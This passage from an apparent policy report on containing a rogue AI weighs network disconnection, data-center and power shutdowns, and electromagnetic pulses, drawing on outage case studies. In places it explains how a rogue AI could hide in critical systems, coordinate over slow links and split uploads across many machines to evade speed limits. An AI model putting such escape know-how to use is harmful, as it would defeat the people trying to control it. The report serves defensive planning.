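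Defenders cannot see all these connections from outside. A computer that looks like an ordinary office machine may be the only one that can send maintenance orders to a pumping station. Before any crisis, owners could list the machines that nobody should restart or modify without calling them first. A rogue AI could use such lists to choose where to hide, so defenders would have to protect the lists carefully.

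### Military AI agents as a threat to critical infrastructure

A rogue AI might occupy essential services from the start because someone had designed it to attack them. Dubber and Lazar make this argument about their hypothetical autonomous weapons, military AI cyber agents. They argue that such weapons are a credible route to catastrophe and would not require an AI far more intelligent than people. The argument has three steps:

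1. AI tools can already do most of the work of a cyberattack, so a fully autonomous weapon is technically feasible.
2. Governments will aim such weapons at electricity, fuel and water to gain leverage, and will want to deploy them as soon as they can, even before fully testing them.
3. If a government loses control of one, it may continue for a long time. A runaway tank or drone soon needs fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself and continue without them.

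For the first step, Dubber and Lazar use the "cyber kill chain", Lockheed Martin's seven-stage model of a cyberattack. They find examples of AI that can handle each stage from gathering information to controlling the victim's computers. They concede that AI remains weakest at the last stage, in which the attacker chooses and carries out the final action. Events since 2025 have strengthened their case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction, and newer models have broken through AISI's simulated company network. But controlling a company's computers is different from controlling a power station, where an attacker must understand the particular equipment to cause lasting damage.

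NotPetya partly supports the second step, since a government released a destructive program that it could not confine to its target. But it was a fairly simple worm, and Russia may have accepted the spillover. A government may be more cautious with a weapon that could choose its own targets and attack the country that built it. Dubber and Lazar cite no government program to build such a weapon, so this step rests on an argument about incentives.

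Past attacks on infrastructure have also been less harmful than many people expected. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, but workers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly had less strategic effect than expected. He identifies three characteristics that have limited most of them to tactical uses and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. Past attacks are therefore a weaker guide to future attacks by AI than to attacks by people.

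The third step is correct about fuel and ammunition but overstates the difference. Software needs electricity, computers and network connections. An agent that disables a region's power also loses the machines it occupies there, though it would be more likely to survive if it had copies elsewhere. The argument makes serious regional damage plausible, especially if many places use the same equipment, but it does not establish how likely a worldwide catastrophe is.

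The hardest part of this scenario for defenders would be having to fight the agent inside systems that are in use. If it has hidden in the systems that run a water network, they have to remove it from computers that are controlling the pumps. An abrupt restart could stop the water supply even if the agent did nothing. Dubber and Lazar recommend research into ways to disable a rogue agent, measures to keep such weapons from spreading to other groups, and investment in resilience, including analogue backups that work without computers.

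Analogue backups have an advantage over the other two recommendations because they reduce the harm from both the attack and the countermeasure. If waterworks staff can run the pumps by hand for a week, defenders can switch off the infected controllers and replace them without hurrying. Manual operation needs more workers than most utilities now employ, and those workers have to practice it. Some services, such as card payments, can't be run manually at anything near their present volume.

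## Disconnecting networks

Cutting the connections between machines is faster than removing a rogue AI from them one at a time, and defenders can do it without knowing which machines it occupies. But everyone else on the network loses their connection too. Cuts that reach beyond a single site fall in Class 1 of Gruetzemacher's scheme, and they could extend to the whole internet. Nobody is known to have made such a cut to stop a rogue AI. The closest evidence comes from political shutdowns, technical accidents and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

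### Organizations that shut themselves down

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer, and Colonial stopped the entire pipeline little more than an hour later. Criminals had locked part of its business network and stolen data. Investigators found no evidence that the criminals had reached the separate network that controls the pumps, but Colonial could not be sure of that at the time and wanted to keep the malware from spreading.

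Colonial began restarting the pipeline on May 12, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and more than 10,000 gas stations ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, and US authorities later recovered bitcoin worth $2.3 million from it. There is no official total for the cost of the shortage. Nearly all the harm to the public came from the shutdown and the panic buying that followed. Colonial might have had to stop some deliveries anyway, since press reports said the attack had also affected its billing system.

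A week later, criminals attacked the HSE, which runs Ireland's public health service, with ransomware called Conti. The HSE's IT systems shut down nationwide on May 14, and full recovery took four months, according to HHS, the US health department. Staff lost access to patient records and laboratory systems and had to work on paper. Thirty-one of the country's 54 acute hospitals canceled services, including surgery and radiotherapy, according to The Stack's summary of PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021).

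The intrusion itself probably caused a larger share of the harm in Ireland than at Colonial. The attack affected over 80% of the HSE's IT, so many hospitals would have lost their systems even without a shutdown. Switching everything off protected the computers that the ransomware had not yet reached, but it also took working systems away from doctors. Disconnecting fewer systems might have been enough if the HSE had acted earlier. The timeline in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, shows that Beaumont Hospital noticed malicious activity and alerted the HSE on May 12, two days before the shutdown.

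The cost in Ireland is uncertain. In April 2025 the HSE (2025) told a member of parliament that the attack had cost €102,099,792 in total. Two months later it described the same sum as its investment in cybersecurity since the attack. Neither description appears to include harm to patients. In 2022 the auditor could not determine the full cost or the long-term effect on patient care, according to RTÉ's *HSE must spend €657m to bolster cyber security*.

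The third case is the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on September 2, announced that the company had responded to an intrusion by "proactively shutting down our systems". Production stopped for about five weeks, and a phased restart began on October 8 (JLR, 2025). JLR recorded £196 million in costs from the incident for the quarter in which the shutdown began. Car Dealer Magazine understood that this sum included the cost of consultants but not lost sales.

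The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that assesses British cyber incidents, estimated that the JLR hack cost £1.9 billion in total, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It counted about 5,000 affected businesses, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*. JLR bore more than half of the cost, and its suppliers and the local economy the rest. DW reported that the vast majority of the cost came from lost production.

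JLR says it initiated the production stoppages. The known damage from the intrusion itself looks much smaller than the damage from the stoppages. ITPro's *Jaguar Land Rover u-turns on cyber attack containment claims* reports that the company acknowledged on September 10 that some data had been affected. The £1.9 billion estimate is best read as an upper limit on what the shutdown cost, because JLR had not disclosed what kind of attack it suffered, and ransomware or a program that destroys data might have stopped the factories anyway.

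All three organizations shut down quickly but took far longer to recover. JLR first restored the systems it needed to pay suppliers and ship spare parts, and production did not return to normal until mid-November. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 39% lower than a year earlier, according to JLR (2026). The fall was partly due to the time needed to distribute cars around the world after the restart, and partly to tariffs, a weaker Chinese market and the retirement of old Jaguar models. Recovery from a rogue AI could take even longer, because staff would have to search each system in case the AI was hiding there.

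An organization that switches off its computers stops any copy of the rogue AI running on them. If it only disconnects them from the internet, it can continue some of its work, but the copies can keep running too. They would lose contact with copies elsewhere and access to any outside accounts or computing power. Copies at other organizations would keep running, so a shutdown by one company helps the wider campaign only if the rogue AI depends heavily on that company's machines.

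### Countries that lost their connections

In January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect the country. Monitoring companies estimated that around 90% of Egypt's networks disappeared from the global internet within about half an hour on the night of January 27. One provider, Noor, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. The government also cut mobile phone calls for about a day, so people without a landline could not call an ambulance. Service returned on February 2.

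The cut was severe but incomplete even before Noor went offline. Some Egyptians dialed providers abroad over landlines with old modems, and others had satellite connections. A rogue AI could use the same channels if it controlled suitable equipment. Within the country, its copies could keep running wherever they had power, and those in the same data center might still communicate.

On July 8, 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, accidentally cut off service to more than 12 million customers, most of them for about a day. Engineers had removed a filter during an upgrade, and a flood of routing information overwhelmed the network's central equipment. NetBlocks, an organization that monitors internet access, measured Canada's connectivity at 75% of its usual level during the outage.

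The loss of a quarter of Canada's connectivity did disproportionate damage. Debit payments failed across the country, even for people who were not Rogers customers, because Interac, the network behind Canadian debit cards, depended on Rogers. Many Rogers customers could not reach 911 because their phones stayed connected to Rogers' radio signal, which was still on, instead of switching to a network that could complete the call.

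An outage like this would be a much smaller obstacle for a rogue AI. Three-quarters of the country's connectivity remained, and copies of the AI on other providers' networks could have communicated as usual. Defenders who measure a shutdown only by the share of traffic it stops could misjudge its effects, because the harm to people depends on which services fail, and the AI is hindered only if it has no other route.

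### Estimating the cost of a shutdown

Economists usually estimate the cost of an internet shutdown by multiplying the output that depends on the internet by the share of that activity lost and by the duration:

cost = *Y* × *p* × *q* × *d*

- *Y* is the country's output per day.
- *p* is the share of output that depends on the internet.
- *q* is the share of that dependent activity that stops.
- *d* is the length of the shutdown in days.

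Egypt produced about $220 billion worth of goods and services in 2010, or roughly $600 million a day. Suppose that 20% of this depended on the internet and that half of the dependent activity stopped. Five days without the internet would then cost

600 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = $300 million.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, estimated at the time that the shutdown had cost Egypt at least $90 million. That is about 3% of each day's output, compared with 10% in the example. The OECD counted only direct losses from the blocked telephone and internet services, not those of the shops, hotels and exporters that relied on them. The result depends mostly on *p* and *q*, which are much harder to measure than output or duration.

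Figures from short political shutdowns are also a poor guide to losses in an emergency. Deloitte estimated in 2016 that a shutdown would cost a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million inhabitants. For the United States, that came to about 1.5% of daily output. A loss that small may be plausible for a brief cut that businesses can wait out, but hardly for a week in which card payments fail and warehouses cannot process orders.

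The formula overstates the cost when people postpone their activity, as someone who can't order a washing machine on Tuesday may do by ordering it on Friday. But it understates the cost of longer shutdowns, because it assumes that each day does the same damage. Gruetzemacher warns that digital disruptions lasting only days could cause tremendous shocks to supply chains. If *q* starts at 20% and rises by ten percentage points a day as stocks run out, a five-day shutdown costs twice as much as it would at a constant 20%.

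The method also leaves out deaths after failed emergency calls. It can miss losses elsewhere too, just as an estimate limited to JLR's own output would have missed its suppliers' losses. The method would be least reliable for a global shutdown, because the formula treats the rest of the economy as intact. Foreign banks and suppliers kept working during Egypt's shutdown and could help the country catch up afterwards, but there would be no such outside help in a global shutdown.

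### Vermeer's three ways to shut down the internet

Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the global internet, and defenders could combine them. Each would hamper the rogue AI, but also industrial control systems, finance, public safety and the military.

**Routing.** The internet consists of many separately run networks, which exchange information about the addresses each can reach. If the largest backbone companies stopped passing this information on, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to act at once because the internet has redundant routes. When CenturyLink, one of the largest, failed for about five hours in August 2020, global traffic fell by only about 3.5%, according to the internet company Cloudflare. Even if they all did stop passing the information on, automatic monitoring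 might reverse the change, or a capable rogue AI might set up its own routes through smaller and private networks.

Vermeer thinks the domain name system, the directory that matches website names to numerical addresses, may be the easier target, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. However, many networks keep copies of the directory's data, so most names would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. The larger problem is that a rogue AI could store the numerical addresses it needs and continue to use them, while most people would lose access to nearly every website they use.

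**Physical connections.** Defenders could disconnect the exchange points where networks join and the undersea cables between continents. A few sites carry much of the traffic, so even a partial effort could seriously slow communication between regions. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, and satellites and private links bypass many of them. Complete disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible to do quickly enough to be useful.

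Each option would therefore cut people off more thoroughly than it would a resourceful rogue AI. Vermeer reasons from how the internet is built, and no one has tested a global shutdown. A less capable rogue AI might still lose most of its contacts if it depends on ordinary names and routes.

### What a disconnected rogue AI can still do

Vermeer stresses that disconnection contains a rogue AI but does not remove it. Copies that still have power can keep acting on whatever they can reach locally, and defenders still have to delete them. Gruetzemacher notes that authorities could restore power while leaving networks and consumer devices disconnected, which might preserve containment and spare people the worst effects of a blackout.

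The effect of disconnecting networks on the rogue AI depends on how much data it needs to send. A large model is far larger than the messages its copies would need to coordinate. The figures below assume a 500-gigabyte model and a 3-kilobyte message, which is about one page of text.

| Remaining connection | Time to send the model | Time to send the message |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center link, 10 gigabits per second | 7 minutes | Far less than a second |
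| Home broadband upload, 100 megabits per second | 11 hours | Far less than a second |
| Satellite upload, 20 megabits per second | 2.3 days | Far less than a second |
| Dial-up modem, 56 kilobits per second | More than 2 years | Under half a second |

Poor connections could almost stop a rogue AI from copying itself over the network while hardly affecting its ability to coordinate its existing copies. Copies that had agreed on a plan beforehand might not need to communicate at all. Disconnecting networks would do more against a model split into pieces across many devices, as in Gruetzemacher's thought experiment, since the pieces could not work together without a network. Disconnection is mainly useful for delaying a rogue AI, and the delay is longest when the AI has few copies and is trying to spread.

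### Coordinating without the internet

Vermeer also argues that people would have to organize the removal without the internet. They would need to tell thousands of administrators what to look for, send them tools to remove the rogue AI, and learn which machines were clean. Much of this work normally depends on email, cloud services and internet-based phones.

Rogers had a small version of this problem. Its engineers used the company's own phones and internet connections, so the outage cut them off from one another as well as from the equipment they had to repair. Some needed SIM cards from competitors. Engineers could not examine critical error logs until about 14 hours after the outage began. Facebook had similar trouble on October 4, 2021, when a faulty maintenance command disconnected its data centers for about six hours. Its internal tools failed too, and engineers had to travel to the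 data centers, where physical security slowed their access.

Both companies knew their own equipment and faced no opponent, and the rest of the internet still worked. In a global shutdown, responders might have no competitor's network to borrow. Governments could prepare radio and satellite links that do not depend on the public internet, distribute printed contact lists, and store removal tools at many sites in advance. But tools made before the crisis might not work against the rogue AI, and people would then have to deliver new ones by hand.

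The defenders would also know less about their opponent. Security companies learn of new attacks from data that customers' computers send over the internet. After a shutdown, a local administrator might find a copy of the rogue AI that behaves in a new way and have no quick way to warn anyone else.

### Partial disconnection

Gruetzemacher points out that defenders can disrupt a rogue AI without a complete shutdown, although the AI would probably continue to spread. They could cut the links they consider most dangerous, such as those between large data centers, and keep phone calls, payments and hospital networks running.

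One way to disconnect a network is to block everything except a list of approved services. The Indian authorities tried this in Kashmir in January 2020 for political control. After more than five months without internet access, residents were allowed to visit 301 websites at low speed. Rohini Lakshané and Prateek Waghre tested the sites and found that only 126 were usable to any degree. A modern website often needs images, login services and programs from other companies' servers, and those servers were not on the list. An approved hospital site might fail in the same way during a defensive campaign, so operators would have to test the list in advance with everything else blocked.

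Defenders could also limit connection speeds. At 1 megabit per second, sending the 500-gigabyte model would take 46 days, but a card payment, which needs only a small message, would still go through almost at once. A rogue AI with copies on 1,000 machines could get around a limit on uploads by sending a different piece from each, which would take a little over an hour, so defenders would have to limit each machine's downloads as well. That would interrupt video calls and large software updates, including updates that might protect other machines.

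A speed limit also has little effect on an attack that needs only small messages, such as a command to a power company's controller. Partial disconnection is most promising early on, when the defenders are mainly concerned about the rogue AI making new copies of itself. They could keep it in place for much longer than a full shutdown because people could still buy food and call for help.

### Prepared segmentation

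Segmentation divides a network in advance so that defenders can isolate one part while the others keep working. Ireland's health service shows the risk of too little segmentation. Its hospitals' systems had trust links between domains, which are groups of accounts and computers under common management. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General, such a link lets a user logged in to one domain use resources in the other. The links helped staff work across hospitals but also gave an intruder a possible route from one hospital to the next.

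Colonial had a separate network for its pipeline, but it stopped the pipeline because it could not quickly confirm that the separation had held. Separating networks prevents a shutdown only if operators trust the separation in an emergency. A company can build that trust by regularly running its plant with the business network disconnected, which exposes hidden links and missing procedures before an attack does.

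The NotPetya malware wiped nearly all the Maersk servers that held the directory of the company's users and computers. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken that server offline before the attack, and this copy helped Maersk recover. A deliberately disconnected backup would offer the same protection, provided that staff update it and check it for traces of the rogue AI.

Countries can also prepare to disconnect from foreign networks. Iran cut nearly all its foreign connections during protests in November 2019, and NetBlocks measured connectivity at about 5% of the usual level. Many domestic banking and government services kept working on a national network that Iran had spent years building, but that network did not replace the foreign services some businesses depended on. Iran used the cut to suppress dissent, and other governments could misuse the same preparations.

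Separating countries in this way would divide a global rogue AI into isolated groups of copies. A group in a country with little computing power could no longer use data centers abroad, so defenders might defeat it sooner. But copies within each country could still communicate with each other, and a country that reconnected too early could spread the rogue AI to the others again.

Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if their own mechanism is compromised. This makes sense if the disconnected parts can run alone, but otherwise a rogue AI could cause an outage simply by attacking the breaker. Operators should therefore segment their networks first and limit automatic cuts to links they have already managed without.

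### Manual fallback

People can keep some services running by hand after a disconnection, though usually at a lower volume. Colonial operated one of its smaller lines manually for a limited time while fuel was available. Irish hospitals continued to treat patients using paper records, but the canceled surgery and radiotherapy show that paper could not replace every computer system. A radiotherapy machine, for example, can need a treatment plan from a computer.

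Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company, managed better after a ransomware attack in March 2019. It isolated its plants and switched many of them to manual operation, and its smelters ran almost normally. Within about a week, most of the division that makes shaped aluminum products was producing 70% to 80% of its usual output, although a unit that supplies parts for buildings had nearly stopped. Hydro estimated the cost for the first half of the year at 550 million to 650 million Norwegian kroner, roughly $70 million. Manual work reduced the loss but required extra labor. The company could also still order supplies and receive payments from customers whose systems worked.

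Manual fallback lowers *q*, the lost share in the cost formula. If staff in the Egyptian example kept enough work going to cut that share from 50% to 30%, the five-day cost would fall from $300 million to $180 million. The benefit would be greater for services such as emergency calls, whose value the formula leaves out. After the Rogers outage, Canadian telecommunications companies agreed to carry one another's emergency calls during major failures. This agreement helps only if at least one network is still working.

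*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants gave priority to resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan made before the crisis. Such exercises can show what decision-makers feel they lack, but they do not test whether the preparations would work.

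Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be readier to authorize containment if they know that society can withstand it. He considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after large disruptions. During a network shutdown, stores would have to sell food without card terminals, and warehouses would have to release it without online orders. Stores would need enough cash and printed price lists, and drivers would need delivery routes on paper. A drill that disconnected one town's stores for a day would show which of these were missing.

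## Shutting down data centers and power

A rogue AI that has lost its network connections can keep running as long as it has computers and electricity. Defenders could take these away by shutting down the data centers it occupies or cutting off their power. But data centers also run much of the software that banks, governments and hospitals use, and they draw so much electricity that switching many of them off at once can disturb the grid for other users.

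### From one model to a blackout

A shutdown can range from stopping a single model to blacking out a region, with very different effects on other people.

| What defenders switch off | Who else loses service | Where a rogue AI might still run |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Its users and the services built on it | Machines the developer does not control |
| One site | Everyone who keeps data or programs only there | Other sites |
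| A cloud region | Customers without a working copy elsewhere, and distant services that depend on the region | Other regions and other companies' data centers |
| The electricity supply | Everyone in the area | Machines with generators or batteries, and other areas |

A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that a provider runs together and rents out to customers.

Stopping one model does the least harm, because everything else at the site keeps running. The US Commerce Department has apparently done this already. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their advanced hacking capabilities. That case did not involve hidden copies on other people's machines.

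If a rogue AI has taken over rented machines, defenders may have to shut down the whole data center. One physical server often runs programs for several customers, and defenders may be unable to tell quickly which programs hide a copy of the AI.

### A fire in South Korea and a fault at Amazon

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea. The fire destroyed 96 government systems, and officials switched off another 551, about 85% of the 647 that stopped, as a precaution against overheating. People lost access to the government's main online portal, identity cards on their phones and the post office's banking services.

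Post office banking returned within days, but officials had not restored every system a month later. At first they did not know how many systems they had lost, and they raised the count from 647 to 709 when they recovered the site's management software. The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files on a storage service that had no backup elsewhere. Defenders could cause a similar loss if they erased a data center's storage to remove every trace of a rogue AI, though switching off the data center need not destroy any files.

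Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, had a failure closer to the loss of a whole region. On October 20, 2025, its services in northern Virginia failed for about 15 hours, although the buildings kept their power. Two automatic processes that maintained the region's address records had interfered with each other and emptied the record for an important database, so other programs could no longer find the database. Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and several British bank and government websites stopped working properly. Downdetector, which tracks outages, received more than 17 million reports.

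Amazon's engineers repaired the address record in less than three hours. Much of the remaining delay came from the restart. The software that manages the servers had fallen too far behind to catch up, so engineers had to limit new work until it recovered. Customers in other regions also had trouble, because AWS used its Virginia region to handle some account and permission changes for its entire cloud.

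One online purchase may need an identity check, a fraud check and a bank's records, each from a different company. If a service relies on ten others, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing when a cloud region shuts down, the service has about a 40% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.95^10). The service's owner may not know that any of the ten uses that region.

### Losing AI services

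Organizations that use AI to answer customers, write software or monitor networks would lose those functions too. During the AWS outage, the AI search company Perplexity went offline because it ran on AWS. Other AI companies may not have enough spare capacity to serve the users of those that go offline. In June 2024, Claude and Perplexity had problems on the same morning as a long ChatGPT outage, possibly because ChatGPT's users had switched to them.

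An organization can sometimes switch to an earlier version of the same model, though that version may share the rogue AI's flaws. A model from another company is less likely to share them but may handle the organization's instructions and tools differently. Staff could also take over the work if the organization still employs enough people who know how to do it.

It may also be unclear who has the authority to stop an AI model that is part of another product. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the software's vendor or the customer's head of IT should decide. The vendor may know more about the danger, while the customer knows whether a warehouse or a clinic depends on the model.

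The defenders' own AI may run in the same data centers as the rogue AI. Vermeer argues that defenders could overpower a rogue AI with more computing power, but this assumes that they keep their data centers running. A shutdown helps them only if it takes more useful computing power from the rogue AI than from the defense. They could prepare by keeping a few models on their own machines at separate sites. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

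### How a deliberate shutdown would differ

A deliberate shutdown could do less harm than an accidental one because defenders could warn users, save data and shut down the most important systems last. But a public warning would also reach the rogue AI. If the defenders kept the shutdown secret to prevent the AI from moving elsewhere, users would have no more time to prepare than they had in Daejeon.

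A deliberate shutdown might also last much longer than the outages in South Korea and Virginia. Engineers there could restart each system as soon as it worked, but after a shutdown meant to stop a rogue AI, they might first have to search each system for hidden copies of the AI. A shop that can get through 15 hours without its payment service may go out of business if the outage lasts three weeks.

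Many companies keep a second copy of their systems at another site, ready to take over if the main site fails. If a rogue AI has hidden in those systems, switching sites could start it at the second one too. An older backup is less likely to contain the rogue AI, but restoring it loses recent work. The accidents are therefore good evidence of which services depend on a data center, but keeping one closed would probably do more harm than they did.

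### What a sudden loss of demand does to the grid

Electricity supply and demand must match from moment to moment. When a large user suddenly disconnects, turbines briefly deliver more power than the grid takes, so generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. The initial rate is approximately

d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ Δ*P* / (2 *H* *S*)

- *f* is the frequency in hertz, and *f*₀ is its normal value, 60 hertz in North America.
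- Δ*P* is the lost demand in megawatts.
- *S* is the total capacity of the running generators in megawatts.
- *H* is the average time in seconds for which the energy in their rotation could supply their full output.

If *S* is 500,000 MW and *H* is 4 seconds, which are invented but plausible values, a loss of 3,800 MW of demand initially raises the frequency by about 0.06 hertz per second. On a grid with 70,000 MW of running generators, the same loss raises it about seven times as fast. Automatic controls soon reduce the generators' output and slow the rise.

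Voltage also rises, mainly near the lost load. Power lines carrying less current lose less voltage, and the equipment that supports voltage under heavy load is still switched on.

Virginia has had two large events of this kind. In one, on July 10, 2024, a failed part on a transmission line caused six short faults in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 MW of data center demand disappeared. The demand disappeared because the data centers' own protective equipment switched them to backup power, not because utilities disconnected them. The grid's frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled after about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above nominal, and operators switched off equipment called capacitor banks to lower it. NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances* summarizes an investigation of the event by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees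 the reliability of the continent's grid.

NERC found that neither change was dangerous, but warned that grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of power plants, not for such a large loss of demand. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 data centers were involved and explains that too much supply, like too little, can make power plants fail and cause blackouts.

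The second event was more than twice as large. On July 22, 2026, a fault on another line led data centers in northern Virginia to disconnect in two waves. Demand on the grid run by PJM, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C., fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, according to Utility Dive. PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability. tED Magazine's *Massive Data Center Power Disconnect Rattles Electric Grid* mentions reports of outages and flickering lights, and says regaining control took more than ten minutes. Both accounts can be true, since a grid can remain stable overall while some customers notice a disturbance.

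A deliberate shutdown could remove far more demand than the 2024 event did. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC evaluated about 33,282 MW of operating data centers. If the eastern grid lost all of that demand at once, and its frequency rose in proportion to the 2024 event, it would climb about 1 hertz above the normal 60. US rules let many generators disconnect to protect themselves if the frequency stays above roughly 60.5 hertz. The estimated rise is probably too high, because generators' controls respond more strongly to large deviations than to small ones, and not all of these data centers are on one grid. But voltage near large groups of data centers could become dangerous much earlier than frequency does.

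Rising voltage can cause a blackout without any shortage of power. On April 28, 2025, generators in Spain disconnected as the voltage rose, which raised the voltage further and led more generators to disconnect. Nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout shows how such a chain of failures can develop, but data centers did not cause it, and the grid already had voltage problems that morning.

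Defenders could not reliably predict the effects of a shutdown. In May 2026, NERC raised its September 2025 warning about large loads to its highest level. It had found that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data center load it evaluated would behave during a disturbance. If defenders abruptly switched off one group of data centers, the change in voltage might cause neighboring ones to disconnect too.

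### Abrupt and staged shutdowns

Defenders could avoid most of this danger by reducing demand gradually. Suppose a grid has 10,000 MW of power plants that can each lower their output by 2% of capacity a minute. Together they can lower output by 200 MW a minute, so defenders could switch off 3,800 MW of data centers over 19 minutes without creating a large surplus of power.

The rogue AI would keep running during those minutes and might notice what was happening. To limit what it could do, defenders could cut a site's network connections immediately and lower the site's electricity use afterwards. Cutting the connections would still reduce electricity demand somewhat at first, because servers that answer users' requests would have less work.

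A software command can also remove demand too fast. AI chips use much less power when they stop calculating, so an order that halted a widely used model everywhere at once could take a large load off the grid within seconds. Companies that train AI models sometimes have chips run useless calculations during pauses to smooth out similar drops in power use. Defenders could do the same on machines they still control, then gradually reduce the calculations.

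Grid operators would need to know in advance which sites might close and how fast. In October 2026 the federal energy regulator approved a PJM registry that will record the location and planned growth in demand of users that need at least 50 MW, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. The regulator rejected a separate plan that would have let some large users connect without new generating capacity if they agreed to cut demand ahead of emergencies. NERC and PJM each sent it further proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These measures deal with ordinary grid emergencies, but a defensive campaign could use the same contacts and data.

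Reconnecting data centers needs as much care as shutting them down. ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* notes that suddenly reconnecting 3,000 MW is no better for the grid than losing it. After the 2024 event, the data centers did not switch back automatically and stayed off the grid for several hours. That delay gave operators time to prepare, but after a long shutdown many customers would press for a quick reconnection.

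### Cutting the electricity supply

Cutting a data center's grid connection may not stop its computers. In both Virginia events, they kept running on batteries and generators, and large data centers commonly store enough fuel for at least a day. If defenders blacked out a region to stop one data center, most homes would lose power immediately because they have no backup, while the rogue AI could keep running until the generators ran out of fuel.

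Staff who can enter a data center to switch off its backup generators can also switch off its servers and leave the neighborhood's power on. A regional blackout therefore makes sense mainly against machines the defenders cannot find or reach, such as thousands of home computers. Even then, copies of the rogue AI on laptops would keep running on battery power for several hours.

A blackout is also slow to reverse. Most large power plants need outside electricity to run their own pumps and fans, so engineers begin with the few that can start without it. They then connect other plants and customers in small steps to keep supply and demand balanced. Spain took about 16 hours to restore its transmission grid after the April 2025 blackout, with help from France and Morocco. Engineers could prepare for the restart if the shutdown were deliberate, but neighboring countries could not help if they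 had shut down their own grids too.

Gruetzemacher places power shutdowns in the most severe class, and backup generators mean a shutdown has to last until the data center runs out of fuel. A hospital's generators may run out in that time too, unless defenders deliver fuel to the hospital while keeping it from the data center.

### Electromagnetic pulses

Vermeer considers a nuclear explosion in space only as a last resort. Its electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics over a wide area without the blast reaching the ground. Vermeer concentrates on the fast initial part of the pulse, called E1, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits. A slower part, E3, can severely damage power lines and the equipment connected to them.

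The E1 field can peak at about 50,000 volts per meter, which would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long. That may be enough to destroy small components. Long wires collect more energy, so devices on long cables are more vulnerable.

Each explosion would cover a limited area with a strong field. Vermeer estimates that an explosion less than 100 kilometers up could affect more than a million square kilometers, but only about 100,000 of them would receive more than 75% of the peak strength. Covering the contiguous United States at that level would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

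(0.1 × 150,000,000 km²) / 100,000 km² = 150

Detonating the weapons higher would cover a larger area with a weaker field. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the part of the atmosphere that produces the pulse. Nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be.

The data centers might survive the pulse. Metal siding on a windowless building reduces the field inside about tenfold, from 50,000 to 5,000 volts per meter, and the same short antenna would then pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry also shield equipment somewhat, and many modern devices have protection against static electricity. Power lines run long distances outdoors without any such shielding. A pulse meant to destroy a rogue AI's computers might therefore leave many of them intact while cutting off electricity to the surrounding region.

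Nuclear tests offer limited evidence of how much damage an electromagnetic pulse would do. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometers above the Pacific, and the pulse knocked out some streetlights in Honolulu, about 1,400 kilometers away. Most of the city's electrical equipment kept working. Today's microchips are more delicate than the electronics of 1962, but some are much better protected than others. Vermeer doubts that anyone could predict the total damage without setting off a real pulse.

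He argues that the option would be viable only if four assumptions held:

- The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics that the rogue AI needs.
- The attacker would have enough suitable weapons and could deliver them.
- The pulse would hurt the rogue AI's ability to reach its goals more than people's ability to survive and respond.
- Other nuclear powers would not retaliate.

The third assumption is especially doubtful. A rogue AI with shielded machines or backups could recover while people were left without the computers, telephones and electricity they needed to fight it. Damage to the power supply might still stop the AI once its generators ran out of fuel, but large transformers can take years to replace, so the public could lose power for much longer than the campaign required. Targeting only data centers would take fewer weapons, but the buildings may shield the computers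 inside from the pulse.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

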